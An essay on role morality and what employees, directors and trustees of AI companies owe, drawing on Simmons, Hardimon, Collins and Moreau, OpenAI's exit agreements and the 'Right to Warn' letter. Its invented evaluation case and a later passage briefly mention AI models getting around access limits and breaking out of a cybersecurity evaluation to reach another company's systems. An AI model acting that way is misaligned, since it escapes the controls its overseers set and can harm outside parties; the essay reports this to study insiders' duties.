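# Role morality and the duties of people who work in AI organisations

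## Roles, duties and jobs in AI organisations

Role morality is the claim that a person's position in an institution can require or permit conduct that people would judge differently in someone outside it. For example, a defence lawyer who learns from a client where a body is hidden keeps the secret, while most people would expect a neighbour who learned the same thing to call the police. Philosophers have mostly discussed such cases in the ethics of law, medicine, business and public office, but the arguments also apply to people who work for, or sit on the boards of, companies that build artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). These people often know things about AI systems that the public does not, and an employment contract may cover little of what they owe to anyone except the company.

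### Job descriptions, positional duties and role obligations

A role is a position in an institution that different people can hold and that carries rights and duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* takes its definition from Michael Hardimon, whose 1994 article "Role Obligations" most later writers on the subject respond to. For Hardimon, an institution specifies a role's rights and duties and organises them around a social function. Stephanie Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, describes the roles in a large organisation as jobs or tasks connected by lines of reporting and delegation, a structure that can be drawn as a chart.

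People can mean several things when they say that something is or isn't someone's job. Suppose a lifeguard's contract ends her shift at five. At one minute past five, her replacement has not arrived and a swimmer gets into trouble.

The lifeguard's job description is what her employer formally requires of her through her contract, her written duties and her managers' instructions. By that measure she can go home, because her shift is over and nobody has told her to stay.

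A positional duty is a requirement that an institution's rules attach to a position. Suppose a swimming pool's safety rules require a lifeguard to stay in the chair until another lifeguard takes over. Whoever holds the position then has a positional duty to stay, even if their scheduled shift has ended. Positional duties and job descriptions usually overlap, but a manager can ask for less than the institution's rules require, or for something they forbid.

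A role obligation is a moral requirement that someone has because of the role she holds. A pool's rule book cannot settle whether a lifeguard has one, because institutions attach all sorts of duties to positions, some of them monstrous. The encyclopedia's example is the commandant of a Nazi concentration camp. His position came with duties in the sense that others expected certain things of him, but he had no moral duty to do any of them. Legal and moral duties can also differ in less extreme ways. Sophia Moreau observes in *Morality and Role Obligations* that most people think parents owe their children more than the law demands, and that some legal duties only record an authority's decision about who can do something most efficiently.

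### Natural duties, special obligations and pro tanto duties

A lifeguard ought to help a drowning swimmer, but so should nearly anyone else who can. A natural duty is a moral duty that each person has towards everyone, without any agreement or special relationship. The standard example is the duty not to harm people, and another is the duty to rescue someone when doing so requires little sacrifice. A special obligation holds only towards some people, because of a relationship or a past act such as a promise. Role obligations seem to be special obligations.

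People can easily mistake a natural duty for a role obligation when they also hold a relevant role. Moreau imagines a professor who leads her students out of a library during a fire. The professor may think of herself as helping her students, but she would have had to help strangers too, so her duty does not come from her role. Being close by does not change the kind of duty either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that when someone on a riverbank has a duty to a person in the water, anyone else standing there would have had the same duty.

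A rough test is therefore whether a stranger with the same skills, in the same place and knowing the same things, would have the duty too. A strong swimmer at the poolside would have to help a drowning swimmer, so the lifeguard's duty to help might be nothing more than a natural one. Suppose instead that nobody is in trouble at one minute past five, but the pool is full of children and the replacement is late. The strong swimmer may go home. If the lifeguard may not, the duty to stay comes from something about being the lifeguard.

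Most of these duties are pro tanto duties, which have weight but can give way to a stronger duty. *All Together Now*, a paper defending the everyday belief that social roles bind people morally, stresses that a pro tanto duty doesn't vanish when something outweighs it. If the lifeguard had promised to collect her son at a quarter past five but stays at the pool instead, she still owes him a phone call and probably an apology. Moreau calls what she still owes a moral remainder.

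### Three questions

Disputes about what an employee owes often mix up three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

A sceptic can deny that roles create moral duties, on the grounds that an institution's rules are only facts about what people expect of each other. *All Together Now* replies that people need social institutions and institutions need roles, so the norms of a role bind its holder pro tanto unless the particular norm is morally objectionable. On that account, anyone who wants to ignore a norm has the burden of proof. A. John Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, places the burden on those who claim that the norm binds, and denies that an institution can bind people morally just by assigning them duties.

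Collins thinks the duties of a role can go beyond what the employer asks. She separates the demands that other people impose on someone in a role from the demands that follow from the role's purpose in the circumstances. She says the second kind can exist even if nobody in the organisation has ever thought of them. On this view, an employee could do everything her managers told her and still fail in her role. But somebody has to say what the role's purpose is, and Collins accepts that people will often dispute it.

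Hamish Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, distinguishes three models for deciding which duty prevails when a role conflicts with the public's interest. On the balancing model, a role adds some reasons, and the person weighs them against all the others. On the shielding model, a legitimate role has its own moral code, and reasons from outside the role have no bearing on what its holder should do. Russell prefers a filtering model, on which a role excludes some outside reasons but not others.

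Russell's clearest example comes from nuclear safety. In 2007 Linda Keen, the head of Canada's nuclear regulator, kept a reactor at Chalk River shut because its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The reactor also made isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals began to run short. Keen said that she had no authority to take isotopes into account. Parliament overruled her, and Russell thinks that both acted rightly, since Keen looked after safety while elected politicians weighed safety against everything else. He points out that Parliament had the information it needed. This matters a great deal, because a narrow view of one's role is harder to defend when the people who are supposed to weigh the competing concerns don't know what they are.

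People may lose something of value when they breach the norms of their role, even if the breach is justified. Eliza Wells (2024), in *Just Doing My Job*, argues that people have good reasons to comply with these norms even when the norms conflict with what they morally ought to do. If she is right, a would-be whistleblower who feels torn is responding to a real conflict.

### Who does what in an AI company

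Safety staff are employees whose assigned work is to assess, report or reduce the risks of the organisation's AI systems. Some work on products already in use. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) describes teams that write usage rules for its products, monitor how people use them and how the models behave, and act against violations. Others run evaluations, usually before release, to test what a model can do and how it behaves. In the first version of its framework for severe risks, OpenAI gave this work to a team that would also forecast risks and report regularly to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company.

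Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group can also recommend further tests or stronger protections before a release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. So the people who run the tests are several steps removed from the person who decides. They know the raw results, including failed runs and tests that never reach a published report, and they know how hard anyone tried to make the model misbehave. Companies and their former safety staff have publicly disputed how much authority such a job carries.

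Researchers design, train and study the models, and normally report through team leads to a head of research. Some study safety but have no say over releases, so researchers and safety staff can be hard to tell apart. A researcher may know how the company trained a model, what it could do before anyone added safeguards, and what the next one will probably be able to do.

Directors sit on the company's board, which appoints and supervises the chief executive. They have no manager. The law gives them fiduciary duties, meaning duties to act loyally and carefully for another's interests or for a stated purpose. They have the authority to ask for almost anything, but in practice depend heavily on what management tells them. When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee in 2024, its *Update on safety and security practices* said that company leadership would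 brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. The committee may therefore first hear about a test from the people whose decisions it oversees.

Trustees are further from daily work. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect members of the company's board, and they have a duty to serve the trust's purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling severe risks, to require the company to brief the Trust regularly. The Trust also gained the power to request outside review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

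Trustees and directors sometimes have to approve a report as well. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, explains that both bodies had to do so when the company's decision to go ahead rested partly on how much its model added to existing risk. An outside party had to review the report on a "highly capable" model if the company had cut a significant part of it, but Anthropic itself judged whether the cuts were significant. A trustee may still need somebody inside the company to tell them what a report leaves out.

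### The evaluation lead

An invented case makes the three questions easier to compare. A woman leads the evaluations of a new model at an AI company and is preparing the public safety report due out with the model next week. Under her job description, management approves the text. The report will name her as the person responsible for the tests.

In one test, the model got around a limit on its access to outside computers in a small share of runs. The evaluation lead repeated the test, got the same result, and thinks readers need the result to judge the model. Her manager tells her to leave it out. He says the test was artificial and journalists will misread it, and he may believe this. He does not ask her to write anything false, but without the result a reader will assume that tests of this sort found nothing. Nobody outside the company has the model yet, so only the company can check.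 As far as she knows, the board has not heard about the result.

No law clearly requires the company to include the result. The company promises in its published safety policy to report on the model's main risks, but it doesn't specify which test results the report must contain. Her job description therefore suggests that she should do as her manager says, while her positional duty is debatable. The disputed question is whether she has a role obligation to press for the result to be included.

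She has at least seven options:

- She can comply, take the result out and finish the report.
- She can object internally, to her manager, to his superiors or through a formal channel.
- She can refuse to sign, so that the report appears without her name.
- She can go to the board, over the heads of management.
- She can tell a regulator in confidence.
- She can publish the result herself or give it to a journalist.
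- She can resign, with or without saying why.

She might combine some of these options, for example by objecting first and resigning only if that fails. Going to the board, a regulator or the press may count as whistleblowing, in which an insider goes outside the ordinary chain of command to disclose serious wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The effect of an internal objection depends on the company. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system, a general forum for safety concerns and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. At a company with the same arrangements, the evaluation lead could raise the matter in the forum, but the anonymous channel would fit her complaint only if leaving out the result broke one of the company's commitments.

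### Five views of what she owes

Voluntarists hold that, beyond the natural duties everyone has, she owes only what she agreed to when she took the job.

Philosophers who derive a role's duties from its purpose hold that a safety evaluator must do what that purpose requires, including things nobody has told her to do.

On the professional view, she belongs to an occupation, or to something that is becoming one, whose standards bind her whoever employs her.

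Others think her role matters much less than what she knows, because anyone who knew of a serious danger and could warn people without unreasonable sacrifice would have a duty to do so.

Those who think employees should keep to their roles argue that an employee who disagrees should normally state her objection and then accept the decision of the people with authority to make it, because an organisation cannot work if each employee acts on her own judgement of the public good.

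## Duties that come from consent

Voluntarists hold that special obligations come only from voluntary acts. This view is appealing partly because the alternative looks unfair. If merely holding a position could bind someone morally, other people could add to her moral duties by putting her in the position and writing rules for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this worry to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who calls it the voluntarist objection to special obligations.

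### Why an institution's rules do not bind by themselves

Simmons (1979) considered roles in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* because he was asking whether citizens have a moral duty to obey the law. The law attaches duties to the position of citizen, so he needed to know whether duties attached to a position are morally binding.

Simmons first points out that an institution need not be useful or even decent to give people positional duties. A baseball manager has a positional duty to hand in the team's lineup card, and a Gestapo officer had one, in the same sense, to help exterminate the Jews. Simmons therefore calls the existence of a positional duty a "morally neutral fact". Someone who knows that a positional duty exists knows what the institution's rules require, but not whether people ought to follow them.

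Some positional duties look like moral duties. A US president who neglects the duties of the office, for example, deserves moral criticism. Suppose instead that Congress could force anyone to be president, and it picked a passer-by who became tired and confused and did the job badly. Simmons thinks the passer-by would not deserve the same blame. He infers that a real president's obligation comes from voluntarily taking the office and knowingly accepting its duties.

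Simmons's other example is an army medic who leaves a tent full of wounded patients to spend the afternoon in a bar. The medic does wrong even if the army conscripted him, so his duty can't come from an undertaking. Simmons says the medic has a natural duty to help people in need. Anyone else in the tent would have the same duty, although the medic's training lets him do more.

Simmons claims that in every apparent counterexample, it will turn out that either the person did something that created the obligation or a natural duty happened to require the same thing. He doesn't prove this, and says he won't go on examining examples endlessly. The argument works better as a challenge to his critics to find a binding role duty that neither explanation fits.

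Simmons gives the example of American civilians whom the British Navy forced into service in the eighteenth century. These men had the same positional duties as any other seaman, but Simmons finds it absurd to think that they owed the Navy anything. A volunteer on the same ship might have owed the Navy obedience, because he had agreed to serve.

The case of the sailor forced into the Navy is a problem for the view, held by the philosopher Haskell Fain, that every positional duty has at least a little moral weight. It is less of a problem for the view that *All Together Now* presents, that the norms of a role bind only if they are not morally objectionable. A defender of that view can say that the sailor's duties never had any weight because forcing people into the Navy is objectionable.

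Simmons accepts that an institution's rules are relevant, since nobody can promise to serve on a jury unless juries exist. He borrows a comparison from Michael Stocker, who pointed out that a duty to cure someone of typhoid presupposes typhoid, although the duty comes from the suffering and death that the disease causes. Similarly, an AI company's safety policy may describe what an employee has agreed to do, but it is her agreement that binds her to do it.

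Simmons uses "obligation" more narrowly than "duty". A person acquires an obligation through a voluntary act, owes it to somebody in particular, and gives them a right to what she owes. He thinks that only four principles produce obligations: promising, consent, fair play and gratitude. The last two apply to people who accept benefits. They may owe a fair share of the work that produces the benefits (fair play) or owe something to whoever provided them (gratitude). An employee could therefore have obligations that she never promised to take on. If her colleagues take turns to answer safety alarms at night, and she has been glad to leave it to them, fair play may require her to take a shift too.

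### Simmons's reply to Hardimon

In "Role Obligations", Hardimon attacked what he called the standard view, on which people acquire the obligations of a job by signing on for it, and role obligations acquired any other way are doubtful. He holds that a role's function fixes what its holder owes, and that the moral force of the obligation comes from the role. In "External Justifications and Institutional Roles", which first appeared in 1996, Simmons replied that a related version of the standard view is true and that this is why it is standard.

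Simmons describes the voluntarism that Hardimon attacked as a very simple version, in which people have only the institutional obligations they freely promised or contracted to perform, and roles that others impose on them have no moral force. Voluntarists can hold a less simple view. Simmons's own book leaves room for fair play, gratitude, and natural duties that coincide with the duties of a role. *All Together Now* also lists him among the philosophers who accept that social conventions can determine what a moral duty consists of.

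Simmons could agree with Hardimon that a bus driver's function helps to determine what she should do when a passenger falls ill, but they would still disagree about why. For Simmons, part of the reason has to be that she took the job, or that anyone would have to help.

### What an employee agrees to

An employment contract is the most obvious evidence of what an employee agreed to, but there may be other evidence. Suppose the evaluation lead signed a contract to run tests, follow reasonable instructions and protect confidential information. At her interview, the head of research told her that the company wanted somebody who would bring it bad news, and she said she would. She had also read the company's safety policy and turned down a better-paid job because of it.

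Promises made in conversation can create duties. If an employee said in her job interview that she would bring the company bad news, she has a duty to do so, even if nobody wrote it down. Here the purpose of the job counts as evidence of what the two sides agreed. If the company had openly hired her to produce marketing material, she would have agreed to much less, however badly the world needed a proper safety test.

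An AI company's safety policy contains the company's commitments, not its employees'. If the company used those commitments to recruit an employee, it may have a duty to her to keep them. She has a duty to uphold them only if she did something further, such as agreeing to follow company policies. In that case, a manager who orders her to break the safety policy is asking her to break her promise.

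An agreement can also cover things that neither side mentioned. A reader made this point in reply to Taylor's online essay *On Rejecting Voluntarism, Willingly and Knowingly*. He imagined promising to sit on a university committee and then complaining about all the meetings and documents. The administration would answer that these were part of the job he had promised to do. The words of a promise have public meanings, so the person who makes it can't decide afterwards what it covered. Courts similarly read implied terms into contracts.

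Consent can create duties that go beyond a job description. For example, someone who agrees to lead safety evaluations has also agreed not to hide serious failures from the company, even if her written duties mention only running tests.

An employee may also add to her duties by the way she works. Suppose the evaluation lead had always told the board's safety committee about serious failures before a release, and its members had stopped asking because they trusted her to do so. If she then kept quiet about a serious failure, they would assume there had been none. Because she had encouraged them to rely on her, she would owe them either the warning or notice that she would stop giving warnings.

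### Why the public has no claim under her contract

The evaluation lead made her agreement with the company, so the company has the right to what she promised. Others may benefit if she keeps her word, but that does not give them the same right. If a man pays a florist to deliver flowers to his wife and then cancels the order, his wife has no complaint against the florist. Similarly, the company can release the evaluation lead from a promise to write a frank public report.

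An employee who makes a promise to the public is personally bound by it. If she told a conference audience that she would publish the result of every test in which a model got around its limits, the people she addressed could hold her to it, and the company could not release her. The company's own promise to report on a model's main risks does not bind her personally, because a company can't make personal promises on behalf of its employees without their agreement.

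Voluntarists can still accept that she has a natural duty to warn the public of a serious danger, but she would not have acquired that duty by taking the job.

### When an agreement fails to bind

A promise to commit murder doesn't oblige anybody to commit it. Simmons allows that the wrongness of an act may make it impossible for anyone to be obliged to do it. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't oblige an employee to conceal something if concealing it would be wrong for some other reason. Most company secrets, such as product designs and customer lists, are harmless, and voluntarists have to appeal to natural duties to identify the ones that are not.

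Missing information can also undermine an agreement when an employer has hidden it, because an employee can't ask about a plan she doesn't know exists. Ordinary surprises don't have this effect, since people can ask about them beforehand, as the committee member could have asked how many meetings there would be. If the company told the evaluation lead that it published all serious results, while secretly intending to leave out the embarrassing ones, her promise to accept management's decisions about the text would lose much of its force.

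Pressure is harder to judge. The sailor had no choice, but many people take jobs because they need the money, and if that need were enough to cancel their consent, hardly any employment contract would bind. It helps to ask whether the other side is offering something new or threatening to take away something the person already has. A bonus for working at weekends is an offer, while withholding last month's wages until an employee agrees to work at weekends is a threat.

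Even a valid promise creates only a pro tanto duty. Fives argues in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism* that conflicting reasons can defeat an obligation someone took on voluntarily. An employee might therefore be right to break a valid confidentiality agreement to prevent a disaster, but she would still owe it to the company to reveal no more than she had to.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

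Confidentiality agreements forbid employees from sharing a company's private information, while non-disparagement agreements forbid them from criticising the company, even if everything they say is already public.

Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote in a 2024 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had routinely put lifelong non-disparagement clauses in employees' contracts. Former employees who criticised OpenAI stood to lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

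Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked nearly $2 million in equity and that the company backed down in response to media coverage. TechRepublic reported that on 18 May 2024 Altman said he was "embarrassed" that OpenAI could have taken back vested equity, and said the company would change the agreement.

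Kokotajlo's refusal makes sense on a voluntarist view. People who leave a company are free to criticise it unless they have agreed not to, so by signing he would have given up that freedom. It is less clear whether his signature would have bound him. If OpenAI had only offered departing staff extra money for their silence, they could have turned it down and been no worse off. But they had already earned the equity, so the arrangement looks more like a threat. A defender of the agreements could reply that employees had accepted this condition when they joined, but that reply succeeds only if the company had made the condition clear to them at the time.

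On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

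- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
- Companies would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism and let employees raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
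- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

In return, the signatories agreed that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before going public.

A voluntarist can easily support the request about non-disparagement agreements, because the people who accepted them were under pressure. It is harder to defend publishing confidential information that an employee freely promised to protect, which would require a duty strong enough to outweigh the promise. The signatories suggested a possible source of that duty when they wrote that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable to the public. This argument rests on what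 insiders know, so it would apply to them whatever they had agreed to.

William Saunders, who also signed the letter, told a Senate committee in written testimony that September that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that companies like it would make responsible decisions on their own about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks (Saunders 2024). He supported laws to make companies disclose test results. Such laws could give the public a claim to information, which an employee's contract doesn't give it.

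Some companies now provide part of what the signatories asked for. Anthropic, for example, has an anonymous channel for reporting policy violations, though the signatories wanted one for any concern about risk. Legal protection has been slower to arrive. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass bills to protect AI whistleblowers.

### Duties that nobody seems to have chosen

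Critics of voluntarism object that people in roles often owe things they never agreed to. Moreau argues that some obligations are so central to a role that nobody can deny having them and still keep the role. In her view, an army officer who ignores his duty to keep his soldiers safe has stopped functioning as their commanding officer. She also thinks that role obligations often don't reflect people's choices, and that people can sometimes get out of them only through great personal sacrifice.

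Taylor argues that if taking on a role were a kind of promise, the promise would often fail by the voluntarists' own standards, because people know too little about what they are promising. Parents and spouses find out what their roles demand only once they are in them. The duties can also change, as they did for doctors who entered medicine expecting little danger from infectious disease and then faced AIDS and SARS. A role may even change the values someone had when they entered it. Taylor adds that people have no power to decide what their roles involve or what counts as accepting one.

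The work of AI evaluators has changed. Somebody who joined a company to check a chatbot for offensive answers may now test models that can attack computer networks. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Voluntarists can reply that people agree to jobs without agreeing to each task separately. Another reader of Taylor's essay observed that someone who joins the army accepts that he may have to die, so it hardly matters that he didn't expect to scrub potatoes. An evaluator likewise knows when she takes the job that her tests will have to change as the models do. Taylor said she was aiming at a stronger kind of voluntarism, which philosophers use to deny that citizens have obligations to their states. She accepts that a role can be voluntary in a morally relevant way even if its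 holder did not fully understand its duties. Her objection therefore does little to weaken a moderate voluntarism about jobs, though it may still succeed against voluntarism about families.

A moderate voluntarist still has to say how much an agreement covers. Suppose an evaluator discovers a kind of danger that nobody had imagined when she was hired. Voluntarists could say that she implicitly agreed to report it, but they would seem to be inferring her agreement from the purpose of the job. If they say she didn't, an evaluator could keep her word while staying silent about the dangers that people are least prepared for. Her consent would still explain why she has a special duty to look for dangers and her neighbour doesn't, but the purpose of the role would determine much of what that duty requires.

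### What the evaluation lead owes

The evaluation lead agreed to more than is written in her contract. She told the head of research that she would bring the company bad news, and her job would imply that commitment even if she hadn't said so. She therefore has a role obligation to object when her manager tells her to leave out the result.

Her manager can probably speak for the company on the wording of the report and release her from her duty there. But he can't release her from giving her honest assessment, because she owes it to the company as a whole, which wants it partly as a check on decisions like his. If he won't pass the result on, she should take it to his superiors, and to the board if they won't pass it on either. If the directors hear about the result and decide to leave it out of the report, she has done what she agreed to do for the company.

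Her name on the report raises a separate problem, because readers may take it as her assurance that the report describes the tests fairly. By letting the company use her name, she would encourage strangers to rely on her, which comes close to making them a promise. She should either get the result into the report or take her name off it. A stricter voluntarist could object that none of Simmons's four principles mentions reliance, and that someone named in a list of staff has promised nothing. But this report will name her as the person responsible for the tests, and readers could reasonably expect her to stand behind what it says about them.

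Her consent doesn't require her to go to a regulator or a journalist, because she has promised them nothing, and her confidentiality agreement counts against doing so. The agreement would not bind her if keeping quiet were seriously wrong in itself, but her contract doesn't determine whether it is. She may resign, although any confidentiality promise that covers former employees would still apply. If she left before telling anyone above her manager about the result, she would be failing to do what she most clearly agreed to do.

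## Duties that come from the purpose of a role

Voluntarists often have to ask what an employee's job is for in order to work out what she agreed to do. Other philosophers think the purpose matters in its own right. They believe that holding a role gives people moral reasons they would not otherwise have, and that the role's purpose largely determines what those reasons are.

The British philosopher F. H. Bradley gave a famous early statement of this view in "My Station and Its Duties", a chapter of his *Ethical Studies* (1876). Bradley thought that belonging to a family, a trade and a country makes people who they are, and that they do not start out as separate individuals who then join these groups. He thought people can learn most of their duties from their place in them. He also saw a limit to this, since a person's society may itself be rotten.

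### Hardimon's theory

Hardimon thinks that roles create obligations of their own, but he claims less than Bradley does. Moreau notes that Hardimon rejects what he calls the comprehensiveness claim, that people's institutional roles can give them complete moral guidance.

Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement whose content comes from the function of an institutional role and whose force comes from the role itself. According to Simmons, the definition covers political roles such as citizen, family roles such as sister, and jobs such as bus driver. If a bus driver's function is to get passengers safely to their stops, being the driver is enough to oblige him to wait while an unsteady passenger sits down, even if the bus company has no rule about it.

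Hardimon accepts that people usually sign up for their jobs, but he thinks that they sign up for a package of duties, and that nobody spells out all of them. A new nurse can't accept the duty to give patients their medicine and turn down the duty to query a dose that looks wrong.

A voluntarist can also accept the package by saying that the nurse implicitly promised everything in it. The disagreement shows up when both parties to an agreement want to drop a duty. Suppose a company and its auditor agree that he will not look at the foreign accounts. If his duty to look came only from their agreement, they could cancel it. If it came from the function of an audit, they could agree on a smaller job, but he could not skip the foreign accounts and still call the result an audit of the whole company.

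Hardimon, as quoted by Simmons, calls the voluntarist picture of role obligations "misleading and distorted". He emphasises role identification, which a contract can't capture. A nurse who identifies with her role thinks of herself as a nurse, so knowing that good nurses query strange doses gives her a reason to query them, without first having to remember what she signed. Identification helps explain why people do more at work than they have to, but it can't show that they should, because people have identified with terrible roles.

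Hardimon has another test for that, which is whether the role is reflectively acceptable. A person applies the test by stepping back from the role and asking whether people ought to fill it. If she would accept it on reflection, because she would judge it good or at least reasonable, its obligations can bind her even if she has never actually accepted it. This is how Hardimon can say that sisters and citizens have role obligations, although most of them never agreed to take on those roles.

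Simmons, who thinks that a version of voluntarism survives Hardimon's attack, could object that a role can be acceptable without binding a particular person. Most villagers would accept on reflection that their village should have volunteer firefighters, but they can't make someone a firefighter by putting his name on the rota. This objection is serious for roles that people are born into, but it matters less for jobs in AI companies, which people take voluntarily and where the dispute is about which duties come with the job.

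### Why a role would bind someone who has stopped caring

Later philosophers disagree about why the duties of a role bind the person who holds it. The differences are easiest to see with an evaluator who has lost interest in her work and stays only for the salary.

In *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* (2011), Stefan Sciaraffa argues that someone who identifies with her role has a weighty reason to do its duties, because by doing them she achieves two basic goods, meaning and self-determination. The bored evaluator no longer has this reason. Sciaraffa's argument better explains what a committed evaluator would lose by producing a misleading report than why a bored one must not produce it.

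Mullins (2019), in *Rights, Roles, and Interests*, also thinks that worthwhile roles are good for the people who hold them, but he says the benefit depends partly on how much the role helps others. This seems right, because otherwise an evaluator who identified with a career of hiding bad results could benefit from it as much as from a career of reporting them.

Erin Taylor's *All Together Now* compares the norms of a role to public policies. A seat-belt law can be good even though seat belts occasionally injure people, because what counts is its effect in typical cases. Similarly, on her account, if people expect evaluators to report failures, and this expectation does no serious wrong in typical cases, evaluators have a pro tanto duty to meet it. This duty doesn't depend on how evaluators feel about their role, so the bored evaluator has it as much as any other.

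In *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, Moreau (2023) thinks that institutions create moral obligations, and she objects to the usual philosophical picture of morality, in which people owe each other things simply as people. Some institutions turn a vague duty into a definite task. Everyone ought to help others to some extent, for example, and a tax system sets the amount each citizen must pay. Other obligations depend on a community's stories about itself. Métis harvesters, for instance, must ask an animal's permission before killing it and offer tobacco in return.

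Institutions can also make people depend on whoever holds a role. An army officer may be the only person in her unit who knows the full plan, and her soldiers have to obey her, so Moreau thinks she owes them special care. She can't pass this duty on to someone who is better placed to protect them. Similarly, an evaluator's employer gives her access to results that outsiders can't see, so they depend on her to describe those results fairly, even if the work bores her. But she doesn't give her readers orders, so her duty to them is probably weaker than the officer's.

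Moreau also rejects the idea that a role's duties bind only because they add value to a useful institution. If that were true, the officer would owe her care mainly to the army, and to her soldiers only indirectly. A role's purpose usually includes helping particular people, so a theory that derives duties from that purpose will leave those people out if it covers only the smooth running of the institution.

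Cruft (2026), in *What are Duties?*, mentions duties to do one's best in one's role as examples of pro tanto duties. He doesn't discuss where they come from, but he explains how a duty differs from an ordinary reason. Suppose a woman has a reason to paint her grey house because it would brighten her street. Her neighbours should still give some weight to her decision not to, simply because it is her decision. If she had a duty to paint the house, her unwillingness would give them no reason to leave her alone, although the harm of forcing her might.

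If the bored evaluator has a duty to do her best, her colleagues don't have to respect her preference for doing less. They might still have to take her exhaustion into account.

### How a purpose can go beyond instructions

To do their best in a role, people need some idea of what it is for. Collins calls the demands that follow from a role's purpose its "fundamental" demands. When a role seems to conflict with morality, she thinks the person in it acquires an obligation to use these fundamental demands to challenge or change those that other people in the organisation have "imposed". Collins counts this as a role obligation because nobody could explain why the person has it, or what it involves, without mentioning the role, so a whistleblower may be fulfilling a duty of her role.

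Collins discusses the scandal at Australia's largest banks, which became public in 2018. Bank staff had forged customers' signatures and charged customers, including some who had died, without providing any service. Ordinarily an employee can reasonably trust that other people are doing their part, since a large organisation divides up the work and nobody can check all of it. Collins thinks overriding instructions would often be hubris. But an employee loses the basis for this trust when she finds out that a colleague is forging signatures, or has good reason to think that the whole organisation has gone wrong. She may then have to object internally and, in some circumstances, go public.

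The same argument applies to safety reports. If a report exists to inform its readers about a model's risks, the person who prepares it has an obligation to see that it does. Her manager can still tell her to shorten the report, change the format or cut technical details that would help criminals, because readers will still learn what they need to know. An instruction to leave out the main evidence of a risk is different, because readers would think they had seen the evidence, whereas without any report they would at least know that they were missing something.

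The evaluator still has to choose which of hundreds of results belong in the report, and a freak result that nobody can reproduce may mislead readers as badly as an omission. Before leaving a result out, she has to consider what readers would wrongly believe without it.

A role's purpose may also give its holder rights. Mullins discusses what John Rawls called "enabling rights", which people have so that they can carry out their duties. For example, parents have a right to hear about their child's illness from the doctor because they have to make decisions about treatment. An evaluator with a duty to make a report informative presumably needs to see all the relevant results and to have a way to object to cuts. Mullins repeats the philosopher Jerry Cohen's observation that it sounds paradoxical to say that a man is a barrister but has no right to plead in court. It would be almost as odd for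 a company to put someone in charge of evaluations and give her no right to report what she finds.

### Whistleblowing as a duty of office

Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* that blowing the whistle can be part of a person's job, although people often picture it as putting conscience above the job. An office, as they understand it, comes with powers and a mandate for using them. Office-holders depend on one another to stay within their mandates, because the institution can't work properly otherwise. So they have to answer to one another for how they use their powers. If one of them can't justify his conduct by his mandate, the others have a duty to call him to account, and reporting him is one way to do so.

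On this account, an abuse of office is wrong even if it harms nobody outside the organisation. A food inspector's colleagues should challenge him for skipping the inspection of his brother's restaurant, even if the kitchen turns out to be spotless.

The evaluation lead's company gives managers the power to approve the text of safety reports, presumably so that the reports will be accurate, readable and safe to publish. Her manager wants to cut the result because the test was artificial. His mandate allows that kind of reason, but it seems a better reason to explain the test than to leave out the result. He also says that journalists will misread the result. That could justify clearer wording, but if he is trying to spare the company embarrassment, he is using his power for something other than its purpose. She can fairly ask him to justify the cut, and if he can't, she should take the matter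 to someone with authority over him.

Ceva and Bocchiola's argument works best for public offices, where outsiders can usually find out what an official has the power to do. But a company can keep a manager's mandate vague or change it. If the board had expressly authorised managers to remove embarrassing results, this manager would be within his mandate. The evaluation lead would then have to argue that the board had gone beyond its own mandate, or that she owed something to people who hold no office in the company.

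### Roles with wicked purposes

Philosophers who derive obligations from roles have to explain why a concentration camp commandant had no moral obligation to run his camp efficiently. His role had a purpose, so if a purpose were enough to create a moral obligation, he would have had one. Nobody in this debate accepts that conclusion.

Hardimon can say that the commandant's role is not reflectively acceptable, since nobody who reflected on it could honestly judge that people ought to fill it. This gives the right answer about the commandant, but it means accepting or rejecting the role as a whole. Taylor thinks that people should assess the duties of a role one by one. She imagines a guard at a slave labour camp whose duties include calling a medic when a prisoner falls ill. The guard's role is thoroughly evil, yet he still has a duty to call the medic. Other duties of the role have no moral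 weight, because they are typically oppressive or evil.

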